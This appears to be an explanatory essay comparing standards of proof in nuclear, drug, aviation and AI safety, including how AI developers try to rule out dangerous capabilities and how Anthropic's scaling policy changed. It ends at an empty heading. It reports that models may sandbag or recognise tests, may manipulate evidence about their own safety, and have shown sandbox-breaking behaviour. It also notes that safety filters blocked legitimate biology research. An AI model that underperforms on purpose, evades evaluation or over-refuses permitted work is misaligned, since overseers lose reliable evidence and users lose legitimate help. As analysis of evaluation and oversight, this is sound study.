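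NRC staff had estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year of a nozzle failure that drained coolant, and a chance of about 1 in 370 that such a failure would damage the reactor core. Together these give a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 a year, which the NRC converted to roughly 1 in 200,000 for the seven extra weeks. GAO points out that this was ten times the level the NRC's guidance suggests for temporarily relaxing a plant's specifications. NRC officials replied that the risk was acceptable for such a short time, and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. None of the staff had told management that the cracks were probably bad enough for a nozzle to come out.

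The *B*/(*B* + *C*) rule is kinder to the NRC than its own guidance was. If the delay saved FirstEnergy $10 million, a 1 in 200,000 risk would be worth taking unless core damage would cost more than about $2 trillion, which is well above most estimates for Chernobyl or Fukushima. (The company would have kept the savings while its neighbours shared the risk, so they might reasonably object to the sum.)

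The estimate was wrong because it covered cracks that could eject a nozzle but ignored the acid in the leaking coolant, which was eating through the lid. A careful decision-maker would have allowed for an omission like this. If there was a 1 percent chance that the analysis had missed a hazard with a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core, that alone would add 1 in 100,000 to the estimated risk, twice the original estimate. GAO's consultants thought the uncertainty, which no one had calculated, was probably too large for the estimate to be of much use.

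Davis-Besse ran without an accident until it shut down in February. GAO could not judge whether the NRC's decision to let it keep running had been reasonable, because the NRC kept no record of the key meetings and sent its explanation a year late. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to save FirstEnergy money. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found nothing in the files to settle the disagreement.

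Requiring proof of danger also weakens the incentive to look for it. FirstEnergy was less likely to be ordered to shut down with unexamined nozzles than it would have been with photographs of a leak. OpenAI took the opposite approach in August 2026, when it strengthened protections for Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical. That approach gives a developer that wants fewer restrictions a reason to run better tests.

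### Aducanumab: the same evidence under a different standard

In drug regulation, the burden of proof is clearly on the company, which must show that its drug works before selling it. The argument over aducanumab was about how strong that proof had to be.

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its developer, Biogen, ran two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. Later data showed that in one trial, patients on the high dose declined 22 percent more slowly than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, high-dose patients did slightly worse than the placebo group.

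In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given the other trial's results. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021, through accelerated approval. Ordinary approval requires substantial evidence that patients benefit. Under accelerated approval, a company can instead show an effect on something measurable that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and confirm the benefit afterwards. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, so the remaining question was whether removing it was reasonably likely to help patients. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on that question. Three committee members resigned after the approval.

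Supporters of the approval could say that the disease is fatal, that no existing drug slowed it, and that many patients would gladly take a chance. This is an argument about *B* and *C*. Someone who gave aducanumab only a 30 percent chance of working should still approve it if the benefit of approving a drug that worked was more than about 2.3 times the harm of approving one that didn't. Opponents pointed to the harm. Scans showed swelling or small bleeds in the brains of about 40 percent of patients on the high dose, though most of these patients had no serious symptoms, and Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year. Many opponents also thought 30 percent was too high, because earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed to help patients.

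European regulators recommended refusing aducanumab. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, announced that it would pay for the drug only in clinical trials, in effect applying a stricter standard than the FDA. Biogen had until 2030 to finish a trial confirming the benefit, but in January 2024 it announced that it was giving up both the trial and the drug, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. Without that trial, a clear answer on whether aducanumab worked is unlikely.

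The FDA's theory about amyloid has held up better than the drug. In 2023 the agency gave full approval to lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, after a trial in which it slowed decline by 27 percent. That result makes the FDA's reliance on amyloid look more reasonable than it did in 2021, although many doctors doubt that patients would notice a difference of this size. It doesn't justify changing the question after the FDA's advisers had answered the first one.

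### Who is harmed by waiting?

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, largely because of AIDS. Patients were dying before companies could finish ordinary trials, and activists argued that the demand for proof was killing people. They had a strong case, because a patient with months to live gains nothing from a drug that reaches the market in three years, however good the evidence for it.

Littlewood and Strigini, who are cautious about unproven software, make a related point about robotic surgery. Human surgeons make many mistakes, so a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk to patients, and could operate where a human surgeon could not. Requiring the robot to be nearly perfect would leave those patients at greater risk.

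Self-driving cars show how a strict test can reject something useful. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a company that wanted to show its cars were no worse would need about 240 million miles without a death. But cars that were 20 percent safer than human drivers would kill two or three people on average over that distance, and would have only about a 9 percent chance of killing nobody. A regulator who required zero deaths over that distance would reject these safer cars about nine times out of ten, and deaths in ordinary cars would continue.

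This reply is strongest when the new system replaces something dangerous and the people at risk are the ones who would benefit. It is weaker for Davis-Besse, whose neighbours would have had electricity from other power stations during an early shutdown. It also tends to come from people who would profit from release, which is a reason to check their figures for *B* but doesn't make the reply wrong. Few people who want strong evidence demand certainty. With *B* = 1 and *C* = 99, the rule requires 99 percent confidence, so a company that is 99.5 percent confident should go ahead.

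When nobody can reach the required confidence, it is sometimes possible to reduce the stakes. If the pump company sells its new pump to only ten customers, who keep it behind a screen, *C* might fall from 99 to 9 and *B* from 1 to 0.5. The confidence the company needs then drops from 99 percent to about 95 percent, and every month of use adds to the evidence for a wider release. This doesn't help if one failure would be a catastrophe, or if the company can't recall the product.

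Littlewood and Strigini similarly suggest openly setting a less strict requirement for critical software, at least for the first years of operation. The public would then decide how much risk to accept, instead of hearing from engineers that a system that had run for a few thousand hours had met a billion-hour target.

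## What evidence can show that an AI model is below a dangerous capability threshold?

When an AI model fails a test for a dangerous ability, its developer still needs rule-out evidence, meaning evidence that the model lacks the ability. This is harder to get than evidence that the model has it. One working cyberattack proves that a model can write one, but a model with that ability might still fail a hundred times because the testers prompted it poorly.

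### Why a low score is weak evidence

OpenAI treats a test score only as a lower bound on a model's capability, because people keep finding better prompts and tools. Under its framework, testers should also have the same access that attackers would have. If the company plans to publish a model's weights, for example, testers should try retraining the model first.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, refusals lowered some of the biology scores, so the company took several scores from an earlier version without the usual safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or did worse than it could, though Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions.

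A model might also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its low score would look the same as a weak model's. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's two newest models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, though this doesn't show that they hid any ability.

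Easy tests have the opposite problem, because strong models reach the top of the scale. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. Once models do this well on a test, it can no longer help rule out danger.

Some tests may measure the wrong thing. One Anthropic test checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, did worse on this test than two weaker models. Mythos 5.1 later met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. These results offer little reassurance, because Anthropic doubts that they are a good indication of whether the designs would work in a laboratory. It plans to drop the test.

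### How much should a clear result reassure anyone?

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models like the one being tested are dangerous, and that the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of safe ones. It would clear 20 dangerous models and 810 safe ones, so about 2.4 percent of the 830 cleared models would be dangerous.

If the test catches only 30 of the 100 dangerous models, 70 of the 880 models it clears are dangerous, or about 8 percent. The developer's estimate before testing was 10 percent, so passing this test is very little evidence that a model is safe.

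In general, if *p* is the chance of danger before the test, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *c* the share of safe models that it clears, the chance of danger after a clear result is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*]

The table keeps *c* at 90 percent.

| Dangerous models caught | Chance of danger after a clear result, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
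|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 44% |
| 50% | 6% | 36% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 18% |
| 92% | 1% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% |

The last column matters more as models improve. A test that was good enough for a model nobody seriously suspected of having the dangerous capability may be far too weak for its successor, even if the test works as well as before.

Running more tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. If a model passes three independent tests that each catch 30 percent of dangerous models, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10 percent to about 5. But if the first test missed the danger because the model was sandbagging, the other two will probably miss it too, and the chance stays close to 8 percent.

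Nobody knows *s* for a real test of dangerous ability. A hospital can try a blood test on patients known to have the disease, but no developer has a hundred models known to be able to help novices make biological weapons.

### Treating doubt as a reason for safeguards

One response is to require stricter protections even without proof of danger. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, a model needed the stricter ASL-3 protections if it had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. This put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to use the weaker protections.

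When Anthropic applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed them. It had ruled out that need for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection, so the standard still distinguished between models.

The evidence on Opus 4 was suggestive. In one trial described in its system card, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Someone with a good written plan would still have much to do before they had a weapon. In a TIME article that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices. He said of someone trying to make something like COVID that "our modeling suggests that this might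 be possible".

The decision was easier because the protections were nearly ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started work on them because it expected a model like this. Besides the input and output filters, they included more than 100 security controls. A developer that had not prepared would have had to delay its release, which would have given it a strong incentive to feel less doubt that its model was below the threshold.

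OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its evidence came mainly from tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, along with assessments by outside specialists. A month earlier, OpenAI had predicted that its upcoming models would reach this level.

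Anthropic's policy specified what the company should do when in doubt. OpenAI's framework left the finding to the Safety Advisory Group's overall judgement, so OpenAI was more cautious than the framework strictly required. OpenAI reasoned the same way about Astra a year later.

Anthropic called the 2025 decision provisional and said it might remove the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are released before such trials finish.

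### Asking the staff

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research, which in early 2026 was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most automated tests for this, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero.

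Five of the 16 employees initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and later reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact the employees who had given the reassuring answer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting this as a no.

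The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees could see from the title and introduction that the survey would help decide whether Opus 4.6 needed a higher safety level, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". A drug company probably would not ask its chemists about a batch in those words and then submit the answers to a regulator.

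METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. This is good evidence, but it came too late for the release decision.

Anthropic itself said in February that confidently ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The policy would have required a similar report if the model had crossed the threshold.

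Employees may also be poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 19 percent slower. The tools are much better now, but that doesn't mean people are better at judging their own speed.

### Asking experts

In biology, Anthropic asks specialists to try to plan a catastrophe with the model's help and then rate its help from 0 to 4. A rating of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 means it offers rare insights like those of a world-leading expert.

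For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic stated what the experts' ratings would mean. A median of 2 would be a meaningful sign that the model could help people with basic training make known weapons. A rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would suggest that it could plausibly help create new ones. More than a dozen experts took part. Their median rating was 2 and none gave a 4, so the model met the first threshold but not the second. These thresholds are about as close as AI developers have come to the pump company's 2-millilitre criterion.

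The wording of the threshold was less exact than the marks. A model crossed it if it could "significantly help" certain attackers create new weapons, and Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did so simply by making people more productive. In May 2026 the company rewrote the definition, and a model now crosses the threshold if it can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The new definition probably describes the danger better, but Anthropic wrote it after a model had arguably met the old one.

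The trials are small. Of the three chemists whose ratings Anthropic describes for Mythos 5.1, two thought it as useful as a knowledgeable expert and the third rated it 0. With a panel this small, the result can depend on which experts are available.

A different exercise tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise. Five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the teams with plant disease specialists, and the best team with a general microbiologist beat one of those specialist teams on every measure.

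Anthropic accepted that generalists had largely closed the gap in this scenario. It still judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold for new weapons, because the model had few original ideas, showed weak strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. This is reasonable, since a specialist in plant disease is not necessarily among the world's best. But one unusually good microbiologist could account for much of the result, and an exercise in which every team has the model can't show how much the model contributed.

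The equivalent exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November had 16 participants in each of two scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results in which 13 participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model. However, no plan had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. The blogger agreed, but wanted to know what score would have changed the company's mind.

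### Letting outsiders measure

By the autumn of 2026, a model would cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could either replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace of progress. Doubling that pace is much harder than doubling each employee's output. Summarizing the Mythos Preview system card, hugobowne's *Autonomy Threat Models* explains that making researchers about four times as productive would not double the pace, because of diminishing returns.

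The second part can at least be measured. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with access to data on unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast the company's models improved on a combined index of benchmarks before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

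In informal polls, employees using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The measurement has problems too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. The benchmarks mostly cover tasks with clear answers, where AI may have improved fastest.

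Anthropic's threshold was an AI-caused doubling of the pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Counting only 80 percent of the 0.9 increase gives a pace of about 1.7 times the old one, below the threshold. The same calculation at the top of the confidence interval gives about 2.4 times, above the threshold. The evidence therefore neither showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold nor ruled it out.

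Anthropic's own figures, which thezvi quotes from the Mythos 5.2 system card, were similar. The central estimate was 1.88, and 32 of 100 repetitions of the calculation gave 2 or more. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The day after releasing the model, the company stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its policy covers both observed and expected speed-ups.

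Anthropic was therefore applying two standards of proof. Doubt was enough to trigger safeguards in biology, but in the system cards for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic treated each model as below the AI research threshold unless it could see that the model had crossed it. A 32 percent chance would never have counted as ruling out danger in biology. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's earlier models was low in July, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

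Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is considerably better than having to trust a survey of 16 people who work for the developer.

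### Is it enough to assume the worst?

Safeguards that cost little compared with the harm they would prevent are worth applying whenever there is doubt. If they cost a hundredth of the loss they would prevent, they are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 1 percent. The model in the earlier example should therefore have them, because it still had a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous after a fairly good test found no danger.

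The same argument doesn't automatically justify halting development, which is far more burdensome. Even the less burdensome safeguards inconvenience some people. Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, though Help Net Security reports that it blocks about 40 percent fewer biology requests than the previous version. Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. If so, many of the earlier blocks stopped legitimate scientists without making the model safer.

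Another drawback is that the label becomes much less informative. Opus 4 was the only Claude model with ASL-3 protections when it came out. By September 2026, Anthropic was routinely treating its frontier models as able to help with known weapons. According to its system card, it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it means that a model slightly above the threshold and one far above it can get the same label. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty made a weak case for action by governments and other developers. Being unable to rule out danger is enough to persuade a company to switch on filters it has already built, but it is a poor argument for making a competitor build them.

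Once a developer assumes that its model is dangerous, the safety of releasing it depends on the safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that they made the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe "low, but still not negligible". Checking that judgment requires showing that attackers can't get past the filters, which is difficult for the same reason as showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. When testers find no way through, the filters may be good, or the testers may not have tried the right attack yet.

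## Can a written safety argument replace fixed thresholds?

In a safety case, a developer writes down why it expects a system to be safe and asks somebody to judge the reasoning. The argument can address risks that nobody can measure, such as how well an AI model's filters will hold up against an attack nobody has thought of yet. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases are now part of leading AI developers' safety policies and international research agendas. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) ties each case to deploying a system "in a given way", so an argument for letting staff use a model doesn't cover selling it to the public.

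### A safety case for a hydrogen pump

The acid-pump company's rulebook has no procedure for hydrogen pumps, so suppose an engineer writes a safety case for running one in a customer's pump house. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up about 4 percent of the air. The engineer's main claim is that the pump is safe enough to run there for a year because leaking hydrogen will never reach 4 percent. This argument depends on three smaller claims.

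| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Even a damaged seal leaks no more than 50 litres a minute | Tests on 20 pumps with deliberately cut seals | All the seals were new |
| The fan keeps hydrogen far below 4 percent | It moves 10,000 litres of air a minute, which dilutes the leak to about 0.5 percent | The fan could fail |
| If the fan fails, a gas detector shuts off the hydrogen in time | It reacted within 30 seconds in trials | The trials released gas right next to the detector |

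A reviewer who knows that hydrogen rises would point out that a leak won't spread through the whole pump house. With the fan off, a leak of 50 litres a minute would bring a 3,000-litre pocket under the roof to 4 percent in under two and a half minutes. If the hydrogen did spread evenly, the room's 60,000 litres of air would take 48 minutes to reach 4 percent, and a 30-second reaction would look very quick. Because the detector is on the wall by the door, the company moves it to the highest point of the roof and repeats the trials there.

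Nobody can find out how worn seals behave until some wear out. The engineer therefore shortens the period the claim covers from a year to six months, after which the company will inspect the seals.

A limit on the leak rate would not have led anyone to ask about the roof. But the safety case exposed the problem only because the reviewer knew something about hydrogen and was willing to object. The safety case still contains a fixed threshold, the 4 percent concentration at which hydrogen burns.

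### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

Safety cases grew out of British industrial regulation. After a fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957, Britain began licensing nuclear sites, and operators came to justify their plants to inspectors in writing. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that industry had too many detailed safety rules, which encouraged people to treat safety as the inspectors' job. Two years later an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people. From 1984 the operators of the most hazardous chemical sites had to send the regulator a written safety report.

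Offshore oil platforms stayed under an older system of detailed rules and inspections. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and the disaster killed 167 people. The platform's permit system should have warned the workers, but it had faults that a government inspector had missed when he visited in June.

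Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case for the regulator to accept. Regulations made this law in 1992. An operator had to identify whatever could cause a major accident and show that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. The company knew its own platform better than any visiting inspector, and would learn more from analysing it than from following someone else's checklist.

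The new system still used numbers. Operators had to show how long a refuge on the platform would protect the crew, and the regulator wanted the chance of an accident destroying it sooner to be less than about 1 in 1,000 a year. British waters have not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. But the platforms also got better equipment and a more expert regulator at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much the written cases contributed.

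### The Nimrod's paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

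Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had been the best chance to find the design flaws behind the fire, and he criticised all three organisations for missing it. Most people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems handed the work over with about 40 percent of the hazards still open and about 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ approved the work without reading it properly. The case rated a fuel leak in the area where the fire started as improbable, although leaks on Nimrods were common.

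Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and to have the people who operate the equipment write more of them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", because the old name encouraged people to assume the equipment was safe.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that careless work was only part of the problem. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to stop once they seem to have enough. This confirmation bias affects honest people too. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the system could kill someone. Leveson also objected that companies often write the safety case after finishing the design, when changes are expensive, and that hardly anyone had studied whether safety cases prevent accidents.

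The Nimrod safety case fits her account well, since the people who wrote it started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. But it doesn't show that another method would have done better, because the same people could have filled in a hazard analysis just as carelessly.

### Making somebody argue the other side

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who have worked on safety cases for decades, accept that confirmation bias is a danger. Their 2020 manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*, makes the search for objections part of the case. Those writing a case must look for reasons to doubt its claims, called defeaters, and record them. They must then answer each one or explain why it is small enough to accept. The case is ready when nobody can find a credible doubt that would change the decision.

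They also want authors to ask whether a piece of evidence could tell a true claim from a false one. One way to measure this, from the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*)]

where *P*(*E* | *C*) is the probability of seeing evidence *E* if claim *C* is true, and *P*(*E* | not *C*) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that the hydrogen detector would catch gas under the roof. If someone releases gas right next to the detector, it will go off about 95 percent of the time whether or not the claim is true. The ratio is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the trial is worthless as evidence for that claim. If someone releases gas under the roof, a well-placed detector might go off 95 percent of the time and a badly placed one 10 percent. The ratio is then 9.5, so a reviewer who began at 50 percent should be about 90 percent confident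 after one success.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University, went further and proposed basing the whole argument on doubts, so that confidence comes only from eliminating them. If an engineer has listed five doubts and eliminated three, the engineer reports three out of five. This is honest about the unfinished work, but a doubt about the paint counts as much as one about the detector.

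Rushby also defends safety cases on the grounds that fixed standards depend on arguments too. A rule requiring programmers to complete certain checks on flight software assumes that those checks make the software reliable enough. Writing that assumption down at least lets people challenge it.

These are good replies to Leveson, but they depend on who does the searching. The Nimrod had a nominally independent adviser. A company can also appoint an official critic who reports to the same boss as everyone else and knows the launch date, and who may therefore feel the same pressure to launch. People also can't record doubts that haven't occurred to them, so a written argument can miss new dangers just as written limits can.

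### How Anthropic moved from levels to arguments

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, combined fixed levels with a stop rule. Each AI Safety Level had its own safeguards, and the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not follow the procedures for the level its models had reached. The company put off defining the higher levels. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear", and that the company had committed to develop the next set of conditions by the time it reached the third level, ASL-3.

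The policy began to change before the 2026 rewrite. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It explained that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also replaced detailed lists of safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards had to achieve. In March 2025 it dropped the commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below, saying that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels. The higher levels remained a reserved procedure, but no longer had a deadline. Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard and then applied ASL-3 protections for the first time.

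Version 3, of February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry mostly call for a "strong argument" that a particular kind of catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. The difference between the two is small at the lower thresholds and large at the higher ones:

| When a model can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
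|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
| Replace rare experts in creating new weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments | The same kind of argument, but covering well-funded teams |
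| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue security research, log AI development comprehensively, test models' alignment and publish the results | A strong argument covering states, malicious employees and the models themselves |

For the most capable models, the recommended safety argument has to cover even misuse by the chief executive and the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

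Anthropic commits to making this strong argument, and to delaying development until it can, mainly when it has or is about to have a model that crosses the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match or exceed those measures, again delaying if necessary. It says it might pause in other circumstances but does not commit to doing so.

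### Who accepts Anthropic's argument?

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Its experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the analysis is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, receive the report and the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

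Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is laid out much like a safety case. The section on misaligned models has eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and a list of limitations. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment unnoticed by Anthropic is "very unlikely". It is supported by four sub-claims, two of which are only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

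Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one. Suppose a reviewer starts at 50 percent confidence in a claim, and each of four pieces of evidence is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the pieces are independent, the odds become 3⁴ to 1, or 81 to 1, and the reviewer should be about 99 percent confident. If all four would be wrong for the same reason, they count as one piece, and the reviewer should be only 75 percent confident. A model that recognises tests could make several kinds of evidence unreliable at once, and the report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, which is unusual because the report is about whether Claude can be trusted.

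Anthropic still has to define thresholds after moving to written safety arguments, because it has to know when a stronger argument is due. It revised its AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

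A Risk Report must have a published outside review if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and its public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require a review, which may be private.

### Good reasons and a broken promise

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. It also doubted that it could meet the higher levels by itself. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That is fair, and outsiders would have found it harder to notice a reserved procedure being filled with something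 trivial than an open rewrite.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, reports another of Anthropic's reasons. If crossing a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has an incentive not to admit that a model has crossed it. Without those consequences, it can describe the risk more frankly.

Williams and Freund, giving their own views and not GovAI's, disliked the new version at first but warmed to it. They considered three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and actually paused, but they had never thought that likely, and it would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used an exception that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, but that would have given it a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could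 drop the commitment and explain why, which they thought was best.

They also criticized Anthropic for dropping its promise that, once a model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. They noted that security against states is now only a recommendation, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They said it could have made more commitments with little difficulty, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for releasing very capable models.

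The new goals are at least fairly specific. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal set in February 2026 to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in the company's public bounty programme combined. Anthropic reported meeting this goal in October, three months early, after comparing the system with bounties run from April to September. The company graded the result itself, but outsiders know what the goal was and can ask to see the comparison.

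In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz focuses on trust. He thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change openly instead of quietly breaking the old policy later, but he also thinks it broke promises that others had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Anthropic could reply that the policy always allowed revisions, but people who doubted that it would ever force a pause got answers like Hubinger's, and the company benefited from the impression those answers gave.

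These views conflict less than they appear to. Habryka himself thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that Anthropic should be held to account for having promised it. A company that makes a promise it cannot keep has made a mistake, and admitting it doesn't undo what other people did because they believed the promise.

The old commitment also had the practical advantage of being clear enough to bet on. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether it would ever force Anthropic to pause, and by the time of the rewrite, the market's estimate was near zero. A similar market on whether Anthropic's next argument will be "strong" would be hard to settle, because people would disagree about the outcome.

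### What does OpenAI have to argue?

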